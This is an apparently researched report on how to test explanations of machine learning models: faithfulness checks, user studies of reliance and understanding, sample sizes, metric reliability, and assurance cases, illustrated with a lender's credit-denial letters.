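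The replacement values matter as much here as they do when a tester removes features from an input. If the reference applicant's only factor is missed payments, unit b keeps the value 1 even outside the circuit. A circuit of h alone then scores 4, so a short history appears to explain the whole score. Average values cause a different problem. If half of all applicants have high debt, the average for unit a is 0.5, a value that no applicant can produce.

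The control test with random weights is also useful here. Researchers often search through many possible circuits, and with enough candidates they may find one that reproduces a handful of outputs even in a random network. If the search succeeds about as easily in a random network as in the trained one, a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of what the model has learned. It also helps to test the circuit on inputs not used in the search.

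To test a claim about a single feature, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, the tester also has to check the feature's label. A feature labelled "late payment" may respond to late deliveries as well. Even if the label is right, the feature may not influence the decision. To find out, the tester has to change the feature's value and see what the model does.

In the experiment in which sparse autoencoders and two other tools failed to improve predictions, Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read internal values but not change them. They ruled out changes because these could have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. The tools did affect the predictions. Sometimes they revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but about as often they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. These results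 are evidence against explaining a model by reading its internal values, but they don't show whether interventions on a circuit would have worked better.

### When a language model rewrites the explanation

A lender might keep its credit model and use a language model only to turn the Shapley values into a readable letter. This adds a source of error, because the language model may present a doubtful number as fact or add a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the credit model.

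*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2026) proposes checking such a text claim by claim before anyone reads it. Its system, FAX, splits a draft into separate claims about the explained model and notes the evidence for each. If a claim rests only on SHAP or on the language model's general knowledge, FAX plans up to three tests, each of which runs the explained model on a changed input. FAX keeps the claims that agree with the results, removes or rewrites those that don't, and leaves out or qualifies those it couldn't settle.

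Kim and colleagues tried this on three programs that play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools. Each program had learned a different goal, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights. To score an explanation, they had a language model derive five predictions from it about what the program would do in changed situations, then checked these against what the program did. The table gives the averages over 41 questions, on scales from 0 to 1.

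| Explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| unedited output of the explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| language model without any explanation methods | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| language model that rewrites their output | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| the same, with a general request to reconsider the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| the same, with claim-by-claim checks | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Without the checks, the rewritten explanations were far more informative than the raw output but no more faithful. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft made no real difference, so the improvement came from the checks rather than from redrafting. The checks increased the text processed per question from 14,900 tokens (word fragments) to 38,700.

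The scoring favours FAX somewhat, because FAX checks its claims by changing the situation and running the program, and the score comes from the same kind of experiment. Kim and colleagues also concede that they did not compare FAX with a system that could run the program as often but did not check each claim. Even with the checks, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model without explanation methods scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. Guessing would score 0.5. The language model had probably learned from its training data what usually predicts these outcomes. A lender that uses prediction to test its letters therefore needs to measure how well the predictor does without them.

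The checks can also remove true statements. If a draft letter gives high debt and missed payments as the reasons for the decision on our original applicant, the system may set each factor to 0 separately, find that the decision doesn't change, and count both claims as refuted. Testing both factors together would avoid this, but the system does so only if the language model proposes that test. The lender's own test always tests the factors together when a letter names a few.

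## Testing whether explanations help people

A letter can be faithful to the model and still mislead the person who reads it. Our original applicant, whose letter lists high debt and missed payments, may conclude that paying off the debt is enough. The lender can only find out how people interpret its letters by running studies with readers.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

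| Level | Participants | Task | Example for the credit letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| application-grounded | people who would use the explanations in practice | the real task | denied applicants read their own letters, and the lender records whether the model approves their next application |
| human-grounded | usually lay people | a simplified task | volunteers read an invented application and predict the decision after a change |
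| functionally grounded | none | a calculation that stands in for people | the lender counts the reasons in each letter |

For an application-grounded test of a system that helps with diagnoses, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) suggests having doctors make diagnoses with its help and comparing these with a reasonable baseline. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three typical human-grounded tasks. In a forced choice, participants pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output for a given input, and in counterfactual simulation, they predict its output for a changed input.

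Proxies save the most effort, but someone has to show that they track what people can do. Counting reasons would be a sensible proxy if experiments had shown that applicants understand two reasons better than four, but without such experiments it is a guess.

Simplified tasks have a similar weakness. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting a model's outputs did not show whether the explanations would help people with a real task. Predicting outputs is close to what a denied loan applicant needs, since she wants to know what the model will do next time, but further from the work of a loan officer, who has to decide whether the model is right.

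### What to measure

A study can measure at least six outcomes, and an explanation may improve one while making another worse. For loan officers who work with the credit model, they could be:

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| understanding | correct answers to questions about how the model uses each factor |
| prediction | correct predictions of the model's output for new applications |
| error detection | share of the model's wrong outputs that the officer overrules |
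| joint decision | share of the officer's final decisions that are right |
| appropriate reliance | how often the officer follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones |
| satisfaction | the officer's rating of the explanation |

To measure reliance, the tester needs the officer's own judgement before the model's output appears. For yes/no decisions, she can then count how often the officer switches to the model's answer. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

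weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's output and u₂ is the final estimate. A loan officer who puts the risk of default at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measures how far he moved toward the model's estimate, but not whether he was right to do so.

People over-rely on a model when they follow its wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose a model is correct on 80 of 100 applications, and officers follow it 80% of the time without explanations and 95% of the time with them, whether it is right or wrong.

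| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| right outputs followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| wrong outputs overruled | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| right decisions | 68 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

The joint decisions improve even though the officers catch only a quarter as many errors. The officers follow the model more often but are no better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. For a group of applicants where the model is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in following it would lower the number of right decisions from 44 to 41 in 100. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this.

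### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in statistics or computer science. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

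Several details of the design make the results easier to trust. Participants were never tested on the explained cases, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. The model was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer themselves. They also had to answer every question, so an explanation couldn't look good by applying to only a few easy cases.

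LIME raised the accuracy of participants' predictions about income by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. The other 18 comparisons in Hase and Bansal's two main analyses showed no clear effect. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be expected to show an effect by chance even if no explanation helped. Practice may also account for part of the gains, because participants answered the same questions twice and no group repeated the test without explanations.

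Other researchers have also struggled to find a benefit. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which heat maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures.

### Transparent models and missed errors

Showing people the whole model is an alternative to explaining it afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data.

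Participants saw a model that used either two or eight features, with or without its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments, and all but one had the same prediction in every version. Differences in behaviour on the apartments with identical predictions therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, even though following it would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

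The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange layout. In the last experiment, they gave some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and among them the difference almost disappeared.

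Asking people for their own estimates first may also help. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. But none of the experiments randomly assigned who made estimates first, so the improvement may have had another cause. A lender could have its loan officers make a provisional decision before they see the model's output, though this would take extra time.

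### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Experts doing their usual work might make better use of explanations than students or online volunteers. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline online purchases about which a deployed model was uncertain. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the study with the same analysts and the same set of transactions, redistributed so that each analyst saw only new cases. They also added two placebo groups. In one, the "explanation" listed randomly chosen features, and in the other it listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

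The columns after the first study's accuracy come from the repeat study. Lost revenue is the share of possible revenue that the merchant would lose through wrong decisions.

| Information shown | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, repeat | Lost revenue | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transaction data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| with SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
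| with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| with random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| with irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the score appeared to reduce the analysts' accuracy, and explanations appeared to reverse part of the drop. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In the repeat, the score improved accuracy, and the explanations did not improve it further. They also slowed the analysts down and did no better than random features.

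Half the transactions in the first study were fraudulent, while the repeat used the real rate of 15%. Analysts who expect mostly honest customers may do badly when half of them are fraudsters. The repeat also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any group, but would catch no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured results in money, assuming that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase and a blocked honest purchase costs 0.8 times its value. By this measure, no explanation method differed significantly from the model's score alone.

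The repeat doesn't prove that explanations are useless for fraud analysts. With 500 transactions per group, it could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about six percentage points or more. The analysts also saw the random and irrelevant explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

### Satisfaction and reported trust

Questionnaires take less effort than any of these experiments, but the same studies show that they are a poor measure of whether explanations help people. The fraud analysts were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, yet their decisions were no better. They also passed about as many cases to a senior colleague, so their behaviour did not reflect the extra confidence.

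Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in participants' accuracy at predicting the model's behavior, so the data are compatible with no relation. A combination of four kinds of explanation received some of the best ratings but did not clearly help participants make these predictions.

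The trust people report may not even depend on whether the model is right. For the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight participants rate 100 classifications of possible hate speech, each with and without an explanation written by a GPT model. The explanations raised trust, but trust in wrong classifications stayed at 96% to 98% of trust in correct ones. With so few participants, the exact figures may not hold for other people.

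Aziz also reports that participants could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. This result is weaker because faithfulness was measured against the words human annotators had marked as important, and the classifier may have used other words.

Satisfaction still matters for some purposes. If applicants find the letters insulting or throw them away unread, the lender should know. But a lender could raise satisfaction by making the tone warmer, even if the letters still gave the wrong reasons.

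### What the studies add up to

Some experiments have found large benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task, experts who saw heat maps had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who saw only the AI's predictions. One possible reason for the contrast with fraud detection is that an expert can check the highlighted part of a picture by eye, while an analyst has no similarly quick way to check an attribution for a fraud score.

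Explanations may also help people decide when to leave a task to the AI. In the two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, three times as many as an earlier one from 2022. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the AI without explanations (7,706 participants). The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

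A comparison with unaided people is weak evidence that explanations help, because the AI's predictions alone could have produced the improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this objection to a well-known study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with a SHAP-based system than without it. The study had no group that saw only the predictions.

The small average gain is the more relevant number, and the link with bias suggests that the true gain may be even smaller. But an average over so many tasks can hide benefits in some and harm in others, so a lender can't infer from it whether its own explanations work.

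### A study of the credit letters

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, summarise the advice of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. They recommend checking an explanation's fidelity and stability before testing it with people. They also recommend that each study include a baseline group without explanations and measure both what people actually understand and what they think they understand. Nobody had yet run the planned studies they give as examples, but much of the advice fits the credit letters.

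The lender could recruit volunteers and ask each to imagine being our applicant, with all four factors and a denial. A random draw assigns the volunteers to three groups:

| Group | Text after the denial |
|---|---|
| control | none |
| placebo | "We assessed your application with a computer model that compares applicants' records with our lending standards." |
| letter | "The main reasons were your high debt and your missed payments." |

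The placebo shows whether any official-sounding text has the same effect as the reasons. It should be true but uninformative. If it gave randomly chosen reasons, it would mislead some readers, and the real letter would look better simply because the placebo did harm.

Each volunteer then learns of a change in the applicant's circumstances and predicts the model's next decision. The change comes at random from a list of four, and the model approves after half of them:

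| Change | Model's decision | Reader who thinks one repair is enough |
|---|---|---|
| clears the debt | denies | approves (wrong) |
| clears the missed payments | denies | approves (wrong) |
| clears both | approves | approves |
| clears both and has a longer history | approves | approves |

Someone who misreads the letter in this way is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. If many volunteers make this mistake, the lender could add the sentence "Changing only one of these would not have been enough" to the letter and test the new version.

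The lender pre-registers the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding careless answers. The main outcome is the share of correct predictions in the letter group compared with the placebo group. Without pre-registration, the lender could check all six outcomes afterwards and report whichever one improved.

The study also needs cases in which the model's output is wrong. In a second file, the applicant has only a short credit history, but the lender has mistakenly added another person's missed payments to her record, so the model gives her a score of 4 instead of 1 and denies her. The letter faithfully names missed payments as the reason, and the volunteer can accept the decision or dispute it. For half the volunteers, the file shows that the missed payments are hers, so the denial is correct under the lender's formula. The lender has to count disputes in both versions, because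 a letter that led every volunteer to dispute the decision would expose every error without helping them tell wrong denials from correct ones.

If each participant sees only one such file, half of the files can contain errors. If participants make many decisions in a row, frequent errors may destroy their trust in the system and change how they behave. Stumpf and colleagues therefore suggest about three wrong outputs in a set of 20 images, and an accuracy of 80% in a study of emergency admissions. They also advise reporting the results for right and wrong outputs separately. But with few errors, researchers have few chances to observe over-reliance. If 100 people each judge 20 images, three of them with wrong outputs, only 300 of the 2,000 answers concern wrong outputs.

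### How many participants

The number of participants depends mainly on how small an improvement the study has to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the expected shares of correct predictions in two groups, and p̄ their average. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each group needs

n = [ 1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

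people who give one answer each. If the letter raises correct predictions from 60% to 70%, this gives about 356 people per group, or 1,068 for the three groups. To detect a rise to 65%, the lender needs about 1,471 per group. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the sample, because the difference enters the formula as a square.

Several questions per person reduce the number of people, but not in proportion. Someone who misunderstands the letter will probably get several answers wrong, so those answers contain less information than the same number from different people. With k answers each and a correlation r between answers from the same person, the required number of answers grows by the factor

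1 + (k − 1) · r

If every volunteer predicts the decision after each of the four changes and r is 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The lender then needs 570 answers per group to detect the larger improvement, which requires 143 people per group.

A small pilot study helps replace such guesses with estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used one to choose a sample size for their first experiment that would give 80% power to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model.

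### Finding the right people

Volunteers can play loan applicants fairly well, since almost anyone might apply for a loan, but experts are harder to replace. Stumpf and colleagues would recruit nurses for the study of emergency admissions, and they doubt that lay people could properly play hiring managers. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three fraud analysts available, so they randomised the transactions instead of the people. This can show whether an explanation helps these three analysts, but 500 transactions reviewed by three people are little evidence of how other analysts would respond.

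Even experts may behave differently in an experiment than at work. One of the analysts found the experiment less stressful because there were fewer transactions to review in the time available. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts also received no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following. A longer study with feedback might show a benefit that a short one misses.

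A study with real applicants would avoid the role-playing, but the law requires the lender to give reasons for a denial, so it could not withhold them from one group. It could instead compare two accurate versions of the letter, for example with and without the statement that one change is not enough. It would then count how many applicants in each group reapply and get the loan.

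## Research needed to make the tests reliable and affordable

Few published explanation methods go through a user study like the one planned for the credit letters. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed a user study. The share that formally defined explainability or interpretability was also 11%, though these were not necessarily the same papers.

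A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted these figures by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), so its true accuracy could be from about 69% to 97%. Errors distort the small figures most. If the model wrongly reported a user study for 5% of the papers without one, more than two fifths of the reported user studies would not exist. The answers also cover only what each paper claims, so the share that tested faithfulness well is probably below 56%.

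Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Because the sample was small, the 44.1% could be between about 29% and 61% in the wider group. The sample also leaned towards academia, as 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities.

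### The case for working on foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into new methods and more into defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it needs, evaluating it on the task it should help with, and giving people a way to act on it. One item on their checklist for papers is whether an experiment could refute the main claim.

They discuss three objections. Existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, new methods may help practitioners sooner, and in deep learning, working methods came before the theory. They answer the last objection by arguing that explainability lacks the kind of benchmarks that let everyone see progress in deep learning. This argument is convincing, and it is a reason to start with the tests, because without reliable tests neither side could show that its approach had worked.

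The second objection has some support in their own survey, where 26 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped moderately or significantly. But people who can't check an explanation may also misjudge how much it helped, and satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

### Testing the metrics

A metric such as the area under a deletion curve is a measuring instrument, and it can be unreliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychology, where researchers ask whether different examiners reach similar results. They treat each image as an examiner that ranks the explanation methods, and measure the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

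α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues tested four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small pictures. The highest α was 0.48, for a deletion test that replaced the 100 pixels ranked most important with the average colour. When the test used random colours instead, α was 0.22. When the test removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods, although it doesn't use the model at all. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset, and they recommend repeating the checks for any other.

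But a low α doesn't prove that a metric is wrong. Suppose the lender compares two kinds of letter. Its own letters are based on Shapley values for the score, and the alternative letters name every factor whose removal alone reverses the decision. For our applicant, the Shapley letter passes the lender's test, while the alternative names nothing and fails. For an applicant with high debt and a short history, the Shapley letter fails and the alternative passes, because it names only the debt. Each method does better on four of the twelve denied inputs, and they tie on the other four. The α is therefore about zero, even though every test result is correct. An α this low does mean that the lender can't use an average to choose the better method for an individual applicant.

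*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) also tests whether a metric responds when it should. Its framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the images or to the network's weights. After a small change that leaves the predicted class the same, a metric should rank the explanation methods in the same order. After a large change that alters the predicted class, it should give the explanations a lower score. The table shows how often five of the paper's ten metrics did so on ImageNet, averaged over changes to images and to weights.

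| Metric | What it measures | Same rank after a small change | Lower score after a large change | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixel flipping | drop in the output as pixels change in order of importance | 71% | 72% | 0.70 |
| faithfulness correlation | match between attributions and changes in the output | 34% | 51% | 0.48 |
| parameter randomisation | change in the explanation when weights become random | 96% | 63% | 0.70 |
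| pointing game | whether the top pixel lies on the object | 92% | 11% | 0.54 |
| complexity | how evenly the attribution is spread | 100% | 17% | 0.56 |

The comparison covered only three explanation methods, so a random ranking would put a method in the same position as before 33% of the time. Faithfulness correlation was therefore about as consistent as random ranking. The complexity metric always gave the same ranking, but that isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the metric doesn't use the model.

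The overall score also includes two numbers based on p-values. One is the average p-value from tests of whether a small change shifted the metric's results, and Hedström and colleagues treat 1 as ideal. But if the change only makes the results vary at random, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Such a metric could score at most about 0.88 overall, even if it were perfect in every other respect. The scoring therefore partly explains why no metric was found to be optimal.

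*Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms that the replacement value heavily affects insertion and deletion scores and the ranking of methods. It proposes adapting the value to each model, which better balances removing information with keeping the image similar to the network's training data.

These studies test whether metrics are consistent, but as Hedström and colleagues stress, a consistent metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, researchers could start with models whose reasons they know and damage correct explanations in realistic ways, for example by replacing high debt with a correlated factor. A good metric would score the correct explanation higher in nearly every case, for tables and text as well as images, and with every defensible replacement value. Zheng and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in the earlier experiment where they added noise to heat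 maps. A metric that passed would partly make up for the missing oracle, so testers would spend less time working out whether the explanation or the test was at fault.

### Agreeing on a smaller set

Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed and combined them into 41 groups. They sort the groups by the property measured, the type of explanation, and how far the test interferes with the system. At the first of five levels of interference, the tester looks only at the explanation and the input. She changes inputs at the third level, changes the model at the fourth, and needs a special dataset or model at the fifth.

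The grouping helps the lender narrow its choice. The lender wants to test the faithfulness of feature attributions from the model it uses, so metrics that retrain the model are of little help. Seven groups of metrics change inputs, and only some of these measure faithfulness. The grouping also shows that researchers have used only two of the 41 kinds of metric on explanations in ordinary prose, though Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 more could be adapted.

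Researchers who use the grouping still have to decide which metric within a group to use, what score is good enough, and how to combine several scores. For example, tests that change features in an order guided by the explanation form a single group with 75 references. Deletion and insertion curves presumably both belong there, yet they can rank the same two explanations differently. Popularity is also a poor guide, because the metrics in the largest group, with 119 references, compare explanations with supposedly correct answers. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparisons with human annotators' answers tend to measure plausibility.

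They did not compare the metrics in experiments. For now, they recommend using several complementary metrics and comparing the scores with those of random explanations. Sarpong and Commey add that testers should report where the metrics disagree.

Researchers still need to run all suitable metrics on the same explanations of the same models. If two metrics almost always give the same ranking, and the agreement holds on new data, testers need only the one that takes less effort. Dropping redundant metrics would reduce the number of calculations for each case. It would probably leave a small set for each purpose rather than a single metric, because a letter that helps an applicant correct her record and one that divides responsibility among factors need different tests. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) does something similar for explanations of a model's uncertainty, selecting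 the established properties and metrics that apply to them.

### Automating the routine tests

Several toolkits contain ready-made tests. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 metrics for Quantus and 11 for OpenXAI, and cite a review that found 86 metrics across 17 toolkits. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, object that Quantus was built for image classifiers, that OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, and that a third toolkit, M4, measures faithfulness but not robustness.

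A lender could still use Quantus despite the objection to it. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies two faithfulness metrics from Quantus to tables, on a computer with a 14-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Routine tests of a credit model should therefore be possible without special hardware.

The default settings are a bigger risk. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 52.9% of respondents had chosen their explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. If they choose tests the same way, many will accept the software's default replacement value, even where it reverses the result, as it can for the credit model. Seth and Sankarapu also point out that people can adjust a metric's settings until they get the result they want.

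A toolkit could prevent some of this by having the tester enter the claim and a replacement value before running the test. It could then repeat the test with other defensible values and save every setting with the result. Its developers should also test it on models with known attributions, because only a hand-built network exposed a fault in the Captum library.

To find out whether toolkits help, researchers could give twenty teams the same model, letters and claim. Ten teams would use a toolkit and ten would write their own tests. The toolkit would be an improvement if its teams reached the correct verdict more often and in less time. The experiment would also show how many working hours a test takes, for which there are no figures yet. A toolkit would mainly save work in setting up the tests and repeating them whenever the model changes.

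### Predicting results with people

Only 35.3% of the surveyed practitioners used a quantitative metric to check correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. Their survey didn't ask for reasons, so difficulty or lack of time could also explain the figure. In either case, they sensibly propose treating the value of a property such as stability or brevity as a hypothesis, and using a metric in place of human evaluation only after showing that it predicts how well people do a particular task.

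For the credit letters, the lender could write 20 versions that differ in length, wording and the factors named. It would measure how well volunteers predict the model's next decision after reading each version, and check which cheap metrics rank the versions in the same order. With 20 versions, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between a metric and the volunteers' results. At 143 volunteers per version, as in the calculation for the letter study, this takes 2,860 people, so it is worthwhile only if many lenders can use the result. The chosen metric would also have to predict the results for new versions, because if the lender tries enough metrics, one will fit the first 20 by chance.

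Language models might replace some of the volunteers. About 4% of the 617 papers claimed to simulate a user study, as did 14% of the related papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at ACL 2025, a conference on language processing. Language models already serve as predictors in tests of simulatability, but a model that predicts well doesn't necessarily respond as an applicant would. A model with extensive knowledge of credit may correctly predict that clearing one debt is not enough, even when the letter would mislead most people. The lender would then send out a confusing letter because the simulated readers had made the right prediction.

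A large number of simulated answers can also give false confidence. Suppose the answers from one language model are related to each other as much as several answers from one person, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier. By the same formula, 1,000 of them contain as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 999 · 0.2) ≈ 5

independent answers. Instructing the model to play different people may help, but someone has to show that the differences resemble those between real people.

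The study with 20 versions could also test this. The language model would have to reproduce the order of the versions and the typical mistakes, such as the belief that one repair is enough. If it did, a lender could use it to discard poor drafts and test only the best two or three with people. This would reduce the number of participants, the most expensive part of many tests, but the lender would still need to test the final version with real readers.

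### Saving computation and reusing evidence

In the survey, 29.4% of respondents reported trouble with the computing resources or data that explanation methods need. Testers have the same problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares explanation methods for images and measures their faithfulness on 1,000 images. It uses only 100 images to measure robustness and the effect of randomising the network, because these metrics take so much computation. Using a tenth of the images makes the sampling error of an average about three times as large.

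Faster algorithms would help with such metrics, but the lender's test already takes so few runs that the lender can repeat it after every update. Reusing old evidence is more valuable when a test involves people or retraining.

Part of a user study can survive an update, because what readers conclude from a letter depends on its text and not on the model behind it. Suppose the lender has finished its study of our applicant's letter and then lowers the threshold for denial to 0.5, as in the earlier example. The letter stays the same, so the lender can keep the volunteers' predictions and compare them with the new decisions:

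| Change in the applicant's circumstances | Decision before the update | Decision after the update |
|---|---|---|
| clears the debt | denies | denies |
| clears the missed payments | denies | denies |
| clears both | approves | denies |
| clears both and has a longer history | approves | approves |

The update has made the answer wrong for volunteers who correctly expected approval after both repairs. The lender needs only four runs of the model, and no new volunteers, to learn that its letter has become misleading. This doesn't work if the update changes the letter's text, if participants saw the model's scores, as the fraud analysts did, or if different people now apply for loans.

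A lender with several past versions of its model could test such a rule on its own history. For each update, it would first use the rule to decide from the stored evidence whether the explainability claim still holds, and then repeat the complete test to check that decision. The rule would be useful if it rarely led the lender to keep a claim that the complete test refuted, and if it would have made most of the user studies repeated after updates unnecessary.

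## What test results can and cannot say about trustworthiness

Suppose the lender's letters have passed its test, the study with volunteers has gone well, and the lender now wants to announce that applicants can trust its credit model. It can first write an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. This makes it easier to see where a conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

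### An assurance case for the denial letters

The announcement combines four statements, each of which needs different evidence:

| Statement | Evidence | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| the letters are faithful on the tested cases | the lender's test on a random sample of letters | the tester ran a different version of the model from the one that made the decisions |
| recipients understand the letters | the study with volunteers | real applicants read less carefully than volunteers |
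| decisions or challenges improve | a comparison of two accurate letters, counting later approvals and corrected errors | more applicants get a loan, but more of them fail to repay it |
| the system deserves trust | repayment records, error rates for different groups, checks of the data, security tests | a serious fault in something that none of these checks covered |

A faithful letter can mislead, as when our original applicant concludes that paying off her debt is enough. An applicant may also understand her letter and gain nothing from it. She may be unable to pay off the debt, or she may see that the missed payments belong to someone else, but nobody at the lender looks into her complaint.

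Suppose 99% of a lender's denial letters are faithful, 70% of the people who receive a faithful letter understand it, and half of those who understand it can act on the reasons. Then about 35 of every 100 denied applicants benefit. Making every letter faithful would help less than one more applicant in 100, while raising understanding to 90% would help ten more. A lender that reports only the 99% therefore gives a poor idea of how much its letters help.

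Even letters that help many applicants don't show that the model treats people fairly. Suppose the lender uses the lower threshold of 0.5, so a short history alone is enough for a denial. Suppose also that, among people who would repay a loan and have neither high debt nor missed payments, 60% of recent immigrants have a short history but only 10% of the others do. The model then denies 60% of these immigrants and 10% of the others. Every letter gives the short history as the reason and passes the lender's test, because the model would approve the applicant if the history were longer. An investigator could find the problem by counting how often each group's letters give this reason, but not from the pass rate alone.

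A good system can also have bad explanations. If the lender replaced the reasons in all its letters with random ones, the model would still make the same decisions and score the same on accuracy tests.

The lender also has to expect some failed tests. If three independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing letters that deserve to pass, those letters will pass all three only 51% of the time. The lender can pre-register the assurance case, listing every planned test before the evidence is collected, so that it can't leave out a failed one later.

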